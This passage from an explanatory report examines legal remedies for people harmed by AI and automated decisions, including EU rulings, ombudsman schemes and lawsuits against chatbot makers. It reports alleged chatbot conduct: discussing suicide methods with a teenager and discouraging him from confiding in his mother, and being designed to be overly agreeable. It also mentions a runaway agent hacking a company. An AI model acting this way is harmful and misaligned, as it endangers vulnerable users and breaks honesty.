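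These rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a loophole. Suppose a bank employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal that a scoring system recommends. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, her involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision. But a rejected customer can't see how long she spent on the file.

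Credit agencies can also be bound by the EU's rule on automated decisions, even when a bank decides whether to lend. SCHUFA, a German agency, predicts how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to banks. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if banks give it a determining role in granting credit, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The court rejected a reading under which SCHUFA decided nothing and the bank's decision wasn't automated because a person read the score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret the rule. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the agency then has to comply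 with the rule, and not just the lender. That helps customers, because a bank often can't explain a score it bought. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants, if employers rely on them as heavily.

The next case concerned what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025) reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the court that had to enforce this ruling didn't know what information the agency had to provide.

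*Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the answer that the Court of Justice of the European Union gave in February 2025. The agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, for example that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. If the agency says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself what to redact from METR's reports.

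The ruling gives future complainants a clear standard. But this customer had to go through several courts over a €10 phone contract, and very few people would do that.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains two further rights, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces their current wording. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national agency that polices products. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling on her case, so her complaint is closer to a tip-off.

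Article 86 is more useful to her. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. She can demand an explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it would still apply when the bank employee clicks "confirm". But it entitles her only to an explanation, and nobody has to reconsider the decision. The act's list of fines for deployers also omits Article 86, so any penalty for ignoring it depends on national law.

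In July 2026, shortly before most of the AI Act was due to apply, the EU postponed its main rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms.

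| Right | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To know that you are dealing with a chatbot | AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026 |
| To know that a high-risk system helped decide about you | AI Act, Article 26 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| To complain to a market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 85 | In force since August 2026 |
| To get an explanation of a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | In force on paper, effect unclear |
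| To have a human review a solely automated decision | GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018, with exceptions |

The effect of Article 86 is unclear because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk until December 2027, so it has nothing to explain. The amendments don't settle the point. They also exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless the design changes significantly. Even so, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

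The chatbot notice is the easiest of these rights to apply. Companies must tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). But a job applicant rejected by software never talks to it, and for another year the AI Act won't require the employer to tell her it was used. The GDPR already requires this, but only if no human had a real say in the decision. In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, but no general federal law gives people a right to an explanation of other automated decisions.

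### Eight criteria from the United Nations

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which include eight criteria for complaint procedures outside court. The last criterion applies only to procedures that companies run or take part in.

A real complaint helps to test these requirements. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, such as his home town. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. Suppose instead that his only option had been a typical chatbot reporting form, with a button under each answer, a menu of problems, a comment box and an automatic thank-you.

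| Criterion | What it asks | How the form does |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Do the people it serves trust it, and does someone answer for its fairness? | Badly: the company judges a complaint about itself |
| Accessible | Do they know about it, and can they use it easily? | Well for users, badly for someone without an account |
| Predictable | Are the steps, timing and possible outcomes clear? | Badly: no deadline and no stated outcome |
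| Equitable | Can they get the information and advice they need to take part fairly? | Badly: the company has the records, and he has a screenshot |
| Transparent | Do they hear about progress, and does the public see results? | Badly: he may hear nothing after the thank-you |
| Rights-compatible | Do the outcomes respect human rights? | Unclear: the company may block the answer but owe him nothing |
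| A source of learning | Do complaints help to prevent the next harm? | Probably well: engineers can use the reports |
| Based on dialogue | Did the company consult users on the design, and does it discuss complaints with them? | Badly: nobody replies |

A form like this suits a company that wants to collect errors, but it does little for the person who reports one. The company could cheaply fix some of the gaps by issuing a case number, setting a deadline for its reply, giving reasons for its decision, and accepting reports from people without an account.

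Small obstacles can also put off many complainants. The European Commission found that reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram took between 11 and 20 clicks. Meta has now agreed to cut this to two, and to let people attach evidence when they appeal against the removal of their own posts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta agrees to two-click reporting of illegal content, avoiding EU fine*). It agreed only after the Commission had brought a case that could have ended in a large fine.

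None of the eight criteria is directly about whether the company must obey the outcome. A procedure could be accessible, open and polite, and still produce a well-reasoned decision that the company ignores.

### The UK's Financial Ombudsman

An ombudsman is an independent official or office that decides complaints against organisations, usually free for the person who complains. Parliament set up the Financial Ombudsman Service through a law passed in 2000 to settle disputes between customers and firms such as banks, insurers and lenders. A customer complains to the firm first. If its answer doesn't satisfy her, an investigator at the service examines the evidence and suggests an outcome, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision.

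According to *The Ombudsman Scheme* (2018), the governing statute requires the ombudsman to decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case" and to give written reasons. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, but she can reject it and still go to court. The firm doesn't have that choice, which makes up for some of its advantage in money and experience.

The Financial Ombudsman Service can now award up to £455,000 for recent events, the limit it announced for the year from April 2026. Its *Understanding compensation for financial loss* explains that a firm usually has 28 days to pay after the customer accepts, and then owes interest, usually at 8% a year. Debt Camel, a British debt-advice site, describes how a customer can ask a court to enforce an unpaid award, but its author has never had a client who needed to. This is one adviser's experience,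 but it suggests that firms normally pay. A less visible weakness is that the ombudsman tells firms how to work out compensation but doesn't usually check their calculations.

The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,872 new cases and resolved 224,261, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Excluding car finance disputes, it resolved 46% of complaints within three months and 77% within six. It decided 30% in the customer's favour, down from 34% the year before, according to *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. As with FINRA's arbitration, early settlements may partly explain the modest rate.

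Firms fund the service through a yearly levy and case fees. Most pay £650 for each complaint after the first three in a year, while eight large groups pay in advance according to their expected share of cases. About seven in ten of the firms that customers complained about paid no case fee. The average case costs £1,174 to resolve, so the levy and the service's reserves cover the rest.

The fee gives a firm a reason to treat customers well before they complain to anyone else. If a customer claims £300, the firm saves money by paying her instead of the £650 fee, even if it thinks she is wrong. Claims companies can exploit this by submitting weak cases in bulk. In 2024/25 they and other professional representatives brought about 153,000 cases, and customers or their representatives withdrew or abandoned almost half of all complaints about unaffordable lending. The service began charging representatives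 in April 2025, and their cases fell to about 51,000. An AI ombudsman would need a similar safeguard, particularly now that chatbots can write plausible complaints in seconds.

Firms fund the service but don't control it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the public regulator, appoints the service's board and approves its budget, and the Treasury must approve the choice of chair. A bank that dislikes a ruling can't withhold its levy, whereas Meta could decline to renew the Oversight Board's funding.

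A bill that the government introduced in May 2026 would narrow the ombudsman's discretion. If a firm had met its obligations under the FCA's rules, as the FCA intended them, the ombudsman would have to find that it had acted fairly. Firms want this because it makes decisions easier to predict. The change could matter for AI because rules written for human lenders may not cover what a model does. An ombudsman free to ask what was fair can deal with a new kind of unfairness before the regulator writes a rule about it.

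### Europe's dispute bodies for social media

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people in the EU take a platform's decision about a post or an account to an independent dispute body. National regulators certify these bodies, platforms pay for them, and people can use nearly all of them for free. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine bodies in eight countries in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Two of the co-writers work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, so they have a stake in the system's success, although the paper's figures don't make the system look good.

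In the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions in an average of 65 days, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could see the disputed content in nearly 3,000 cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The Appeals Centre began with a grant from the trust that Meta funds to run its Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, but this doesn't seem to have made it lenient toward Meta. Among posts that someone had reported and the platform had left up, it overruled Meta's Instagram in 71% of cases, a higher rate than for any other platform.

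In the other 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre found for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the content. The problem is worst for people whose accounts were suspended. The Appeals Centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. Meta's Oversight Board has also raised due process concerns about how the company bans accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

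No decision under Article 21, including a default ruling, binds the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. Three groups that campaign against hate speech obtained more than 1,000 decisions from the Appeals Centre, which knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Eder and colleagues give figures from User Rights showing that complainants eventually got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms. Since all three companies work under the same law, the difference must come largely from how far each chooses to cooperate, though the mix of cases may explain some of it.

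| | Financial Ombudsman | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in the year to March 2026 | 214,872 | Over 24,000, about half eligible |
| Decided for the complainant | 30% | 59% where it saw the content |
| Time | 46% within three months | 65 days on average |
| Who pays | Financial firms | Platforms |
| If the company withholds evidence | The ombudsman can legally demand it | The user wins by default |
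| Must the company obey? | Yes, if the customer accepts | No |

The Appeals Centre rules for complainants about twice as often as the Financial Ombudsman, but someone with a dispute against Meta is much less likely to get a remedy than a bank customer. For complainants, binding decisions and access to evidence matter more than a sympathetic adjudicator.

A high overturn rate is also ambiguous evidence about the platforms, because people tend to bring their strongest cases. Users can also choose which certified body to use while the platform pays, so a body that often sides with users will attract more work. Auditors have the opposite incentive, since they gain business by pleasing the company. The bodies' incentive to side with users is a reason to be cautious about making every decision binding. A narrower reform would make default decisions binding until the platform sends the evidence,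 which would not burden a platform that cooperates.

These bodies also handle only a tiny share of disputes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal appeals over two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. That is nearly 50 million corrections, thousands of times more than any outside body has made. A company's own appeals desk will always be the main source of redress for ordinary mistakes, and an outside body does most good by giving the company a reason to run that desk properly.

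### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Financial Ombudsman and the Article 21 bodies mostly decide one complaint at a time. In the Netherlands, thousands of families suffered similar wrongs, and for years their separate appeals corrected almost nothing.

The Dutch state pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a model to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told these officials why an application had scored highly. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the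 Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The model picked out only some of the victims, and it did not decide that anyone had committed fraud. A fraud team also targeted whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. Most of the damage came from how the authority then treated parents. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's allowance back. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might owe all €10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them an affordable repayment plan, and some lost their homes.

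Many parents appealed, but most were unsuccessful. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, describes why. The authority often didn't tell parents what was wrong with their paperwork, and it left relevant documents out of the files it gave to judges. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held until October 2019 that the law required repayment in full, so lower judges had little room to reduce even sums they found outrageous. Each file seemed to show only one parent with missing receipts. Someone would have had to compare thousands of files to see that the model was making checks more likely for people without Dutch nationality.

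A right to human review would have helped very little. An official had already looked at each file the model flagged, so the decision wasn't solely automated. The model determined who faced a check, not what the check concluded, so even the SCHUFA ruling probably wouldn't have covered it.

The National Ombudsman spotted part of the pattern early. In 2017 it reported on 232 families whose allowance the authority had stopped, and recommended compensation, but it could not order the authority to pay. The first families received compensation at the end of 2019, after two members of parliament and several journalists had pursued the affair and a government-appointed commission had backed the parents.

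In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged, and a month later it resigned over the scandal. It chose a flat sum because individual assessments would take too long. But officials still had to work out from old and incomplete files which of the nearly 70,000 applicants qualified. They have recognised more than 40,000. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 faced further assessments that often took years. The cost to the state has grown to well over €5 billion, far more than the authority could have expected to recover from these families.

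### From one complaint to everyone affected

The Dutch case suggests that a complaint body needs the power to open an inquiry without waiting for the right complaint, and to demand the records that would reveal a pattern. The 2017 report shows that investigative powers aren't enough, because the National Ombudsman could investigate a whole group but nobody had to act on what it found. The body also needs the power to suspend a practice while it investigates, and to extend a finding to everyone in the same position.

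Suppose a rejected applicant proves that a hiring tool misread her foreign degree as no degree. An ordinary complaints office would close the case after having the employer reconsider her application. A body with wider powers would make the developer search its records for every applicant with a foreign degree. If it found 3,000 of them, the employers would have to reconsider them, or compensate them where the job had been filled, even if they had never heard of the tool.

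Britain has begun to do something similar with car loans. Lenders had paid car dealers commission that many buyers knew nothing about, and many complaints followed. The FCA paused the handling of these complaints and announced plans for an industry-wide redress scheme. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported that new cases fell from 14,400 in one quarter to 400 in the same quarter a year later. Such a scheme can pay people by a common formula, without a separate dispute over each loan.

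But the handover has been slow. At the end of March 2026, unresolved legal and regulatory questions were holding up about 93,000 of the ombudsman's cases, most of them about car finance. The ombudsman has since rejected a batch of these complaints in which the commission was small or the buyer had paid no interest. This reduced the overall share of complaints it upheld to 26% between April and June, the Financial Ombudsman Service reported. The bill now before Parliament would give the FCA more tools for mass redress and require the ombudsman to consult it when a complaint might have wider implications.

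Companies have a fair objection to giving one body all these powers. A mistaken ruling might cost a lender £500 on a single loan, but £500 million if extended to a million customers. A body that chooses whom to investigate may also be reluctant to conclude that it chose badly. Britain deals with this by leaving individual complaints to the ombudsman and industry-wide orders to the regulator. A single body could instead keep its investigators separate from its decision-makers and let the company appeal before a mass order takes effect.

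Under either design, the company must still have the records when someone complains. The British bill would generally give people up to ten years to bring a complaint to the ombudsman. If a similar limit applied to automated decisions, companies might have to keep the data behind each one for a decade, which would conflict with the GDPR's principle that they should delete personal data they no longer need.

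## Getting a remedy through the courts

Where no ombudsman can order a company to pay, a harmed person has to sue. A court can make the company hand over its records, and can seize its property if it ignores a judgment. But the claimant has to build the case that an ombudsman's investigator would otherwise build for her, and she usually has to find the money for it.

### What a claimant has to show

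Suppose a woman asks her pharmacy's chatbot how much of a medicine she can safely take. It gives a dose that is far too high, and she spends a week in hospital. The pharmacy bought the chatbot from a software firm, which built it on a large developer's general-purpose model.

She needs a legal ground for holding one of these companies liable. She can argue that it was negligent, meaning it owed her a duty of care and was careless, or that its product was defective. One wrong answer doesn't prove either. If her lawyer asks the same question a month later, the chatbot may get it right, because a model's answers vary and the software firm may have updated the model. The companies hold the logs and test results that would show how often the chatbot got doses wrong.

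She also has to prove causation, meaning that she took the dose because of the answer. If she sues the developer, she has to show that the fault lay in the model, not in the instructions the software firm added. Even the developer's engineers may not know why the model gave that answer.

The law compensates only some kinds of harm. Hospital bills and lost pay qualify almost everywhere. A job applicant whom software ranked too low has a weaker claim, because she might not have got the job even with a correct ranking.

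She then needs a defendant that she can sue and that can pay damages. The pharmacy can blame the software firm, and the software firm can blame the developer, which may be in another country. If the software firm was at fault and has since closed, she may win a judgment and collect nothing.

Last, somebody has to pay for the case. American injury lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, commonly a third. If this case would cost a lawyer $60,000 in time and experts' fees and has an even chance of success, the claim must be worth $360,000 for the lawyer to break even. A claim for a week in hospital may be worth $20,000. This is probably one reason the best-known suits against chatbot companies concern deaths.

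### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

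The defendants argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to a news report carried by MTSU, a Tennessee university, she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive that output. She also allowed claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the technology.

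On product liability, the judge distinguished the app's design from what its characters said. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her order, which called the app a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore challenge a design that let characters pose as real people. This distinction is hard to make for a chatbot because its design determines what it says.

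No jury tested the theory. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties settled in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. A settlement can be a good remedy for the family that signs it, but it leaves the next family without a finding to rely on. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. He also thought such suits might overrun the AI industry.

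In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn of its dangers, and was negligent. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his mother, while OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for such conversations before he died.

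OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the court that November, it said he had been suicidal for years and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which forbid anyone under 18 to use the service without a parent's consent. The claim that he had long been suicidal is a serious challenge on causation, because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. The argument about the terms is weaker, because OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without reading them. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

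### The duty to warn in Tumbler Ridge

Most people hurt in the Tumbler Ridge shooting had no dealings with OpenAI, so their first difficulty is showing that it owed them a legal duty. As of late November, OpenAI faced 38 suits over the shooting in a US federal court, including one from British Columbia, according to CIVICUS LENS. Thirty of them were filed in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

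The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the killer. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the company denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

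That duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a particular woman, and later killed her. American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but the court made an exception for therapists because of their relationship with the patient. OpenAI has a reasonable argument that a chatbot company is further removed than a therapist, particularly if the user named no victim. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI's staff had reviewed this user's account and found it alarming enough to ban. They also point out that the company once locked down its offices and called the San Francisco police about a threat to its own employees.

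Caio Machado, the policy researcher whom CIVICUS LENS interviewed, warns that a broad duty could push companies to report ambiguous conversations, including those of people writing fiction. A court could address some of this concern by limiting the duty to cases that trained staff have already judged to be serious threats.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the killer's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals are evidence that the company's safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that it had many warnings about one user, which could count against it when deciding whether it should have told someone.

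According to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026), OpenAI had argued in September that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The request has some merit, since the shooting happened there and most of the witnesses live there. It could also save the company a lot of money, because Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, at a little under C$500,000 in today's money, while California has no such cap for most injuries.

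The suits have already produced evidence that OpenAI had refused to share. British Columbia obtained the killer's chat logs only by suing. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in early December a California judge ordered the conversations made public with only narrow redactions.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

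American law forbids employers to use a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group without good reason, even if the exclusion is unintentional. When Workday was sued under this law, it argued that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. The ruling makes it much harder for a software maker to avoid liability by arguing that its customers are responsible.

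In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim. Workday had said that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned, so the collective action could be enormous, although each applicant has to opt in. Those rulings didn't decide whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. The suit may eventually produce better evidence on that than New York's published bias audits, because a judge can order Workday to disclose results that employers have preferred to keep private.

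### Europe's new product liability rules

European countries have held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s. This means a claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. It was never clear whether the old rules covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by treating software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

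A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A company that designs a system able to develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for that behaviour and for defects that its own later updates introduce.

These rules would make several parts of the case easier for the woman with the wrong dose. Once she shows her claim is plausible, perhaps with a screenshot and her hospital records, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. The court must protect trade secrets, but can do so by restricting who sees them.

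If a company doesn't disclose the evidence the court ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If she has established a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works to establish this difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

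If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any one of them, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can pursue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. No contract can exclude or cap this liability. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine breached its terms would probably be weaker under the directive, since courts must take account of foreseeable misuse, including by children. Courts may still reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault.

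| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's design flaw leads to a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| A faulty update destroys a family's photos | Yes, unless the family can recover them for free |
| The same update destroys a company's accounts | No: the data is for professional use |
| An AI agent loses a customer's savings | No: the loss is purely financial |
| Hiring software discriminates by race | No |
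| A face recognition match leads to a wrongful arrest | Not for the time in jail alone |

The exclusion of purely financial loss will matter more as people let AI agents spend their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes, and the directive doesn't change that. Victims of excluded harms can still sue under other laws, but without the directive's presumptions.

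The directive also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against a woman who had a severe reaction after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The article should have said minutes, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will surely cite that case if someone sues it over a wrong dose. The claimant could answer that a newspaper prints a fixed text, whereas software generated this advice for them and should have checked for dangerous doses. That argument seems good, but courts haven't settled it.

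National parliaments also have to turn the directive into law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported five days before the deadline that the Austrian government had not yet sent parliament a bill. An Austrian generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, although courts must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### The directive that Europe dropped

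In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally did so in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

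The proposal would have helped victims of discrimination, whom the product rules leave out. EU law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once a rejected applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination. But in 2012 the EU's highest court held that an applicant has no right to learn who got the job, although an employer's refusal to give any information can count against it. When an employer uses hiring software, those facts are mostly in the employer's or developer's records. An order to disclose them could have given applicants who suspected discrimination the evidence to bring a case.

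Campaigners may overstate what Europe lost. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal was apparently not meant to cover harm from a human's decision when AI had only made a recommendation, such as when a recruiter accepts the software's ranking. The proposal also left each country to define fault. The article still concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, which seems right because even a limited presumption is better for claimants than none.

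The argument over AI liability revived in the European Parliament in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, but the Act gives a harmed person no right to compensation. Van Sparrentak's example is also a poor one, because the product rules already cover software that physically injures someone. The gaps are discrimination, purely financial loss, and harm to other businesses.

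The Hugging Face breach falls into the last of these. Only natural persons can claim under the product liability rules, so a company hacked by a runaway agent has to use other laws. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of parliament see a gap where companies' experiments harm outsiders. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

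### Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers

Many American consumers give up their right to sue when they click "I agree". An arbitration clause sends any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The same contract often contains a class-action waiver, which stops customers from combining their claims. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included both and given new users a short period to opt out.

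The waiver most harms people with small claims. The million people overcharged by $20 each in the earlier example could afford lawyers together, but one person's claim wouldn't pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. In 2011 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a couple whom AT&T had charged $30.22 in tax on phones advertised as free, and ruled that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against such waivers.

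Arbitration can be cheaper and quicker than a trial, which helps someone with a moderate claim. But it is usually private, so an award doesn't alert other victims. A company that arbitrates often can also learn which arbitrators suit it, as large brokerages apparently did at FINRA. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a US Senate hearing that Character.AI had forced her family's claim into arbitration and argued that its liability was limited to $100. The company denied having claimed that limit.

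These clauses generally can't bind someone who never agreed to them, such as Angela Lipps, and a court may refuse to enforce one against a child. A company that didn't sign the contract may also be unable to enforce the clause. In a suit over Microsoft's cloud computing deal with OpenAI, the judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Lawyers have also put pressure on companies by filing thousands of individual arbitration cases at once, which can leave a company owing millions of dollars in fees before any case is heard.

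### Suits by states and consumer groups

A state that sues in its own name hasn't signed an arbitration clause and doesn't need a victim who can afford a lawyer. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that the company misled consumers about the product's safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want damages, civil penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

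OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants states to make policies for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023.

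Consumer protection law suits this kind of case because a state can generally win penalties by proving that a company deceived the public, without having to prove that the product caused a particular death. The sums can also be large. Kansas allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, so 10,000 violations could cost a company $100 million. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta has agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. Sums this large are a far stronger deterrent than the $1 million maximum in California's AI transparency act.

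Penalties usually go to the state, however, and a harmed family may receive nothing unless the settlement includes compensation. Some of the suits also ask courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge in a consumer case is poorly placed to assess alignment, since specialists disagree about how to measure it.

In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people at once, including under the product liability rules. They could spread the cost of one technical expert over thousands of claims. But in many countries these lawsuits cover only people who join, and people who never learn that an AI system affected them won't.

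### Is liability enough by itself?

Some people would rely on lawsuits instead of detailed AI regulation. A legislature doesn't know which safeguards a model will need next year, but a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has reason to find out. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause, but it is hard to believe they made no difference.

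Liability makes a promise more credible by raising the loss from breaking it. It fails when the company can't pay that loss. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which takes its title from the legal term for a defendant with too little money to pay a judgment. A company that considers only its own finances will take a precaution if

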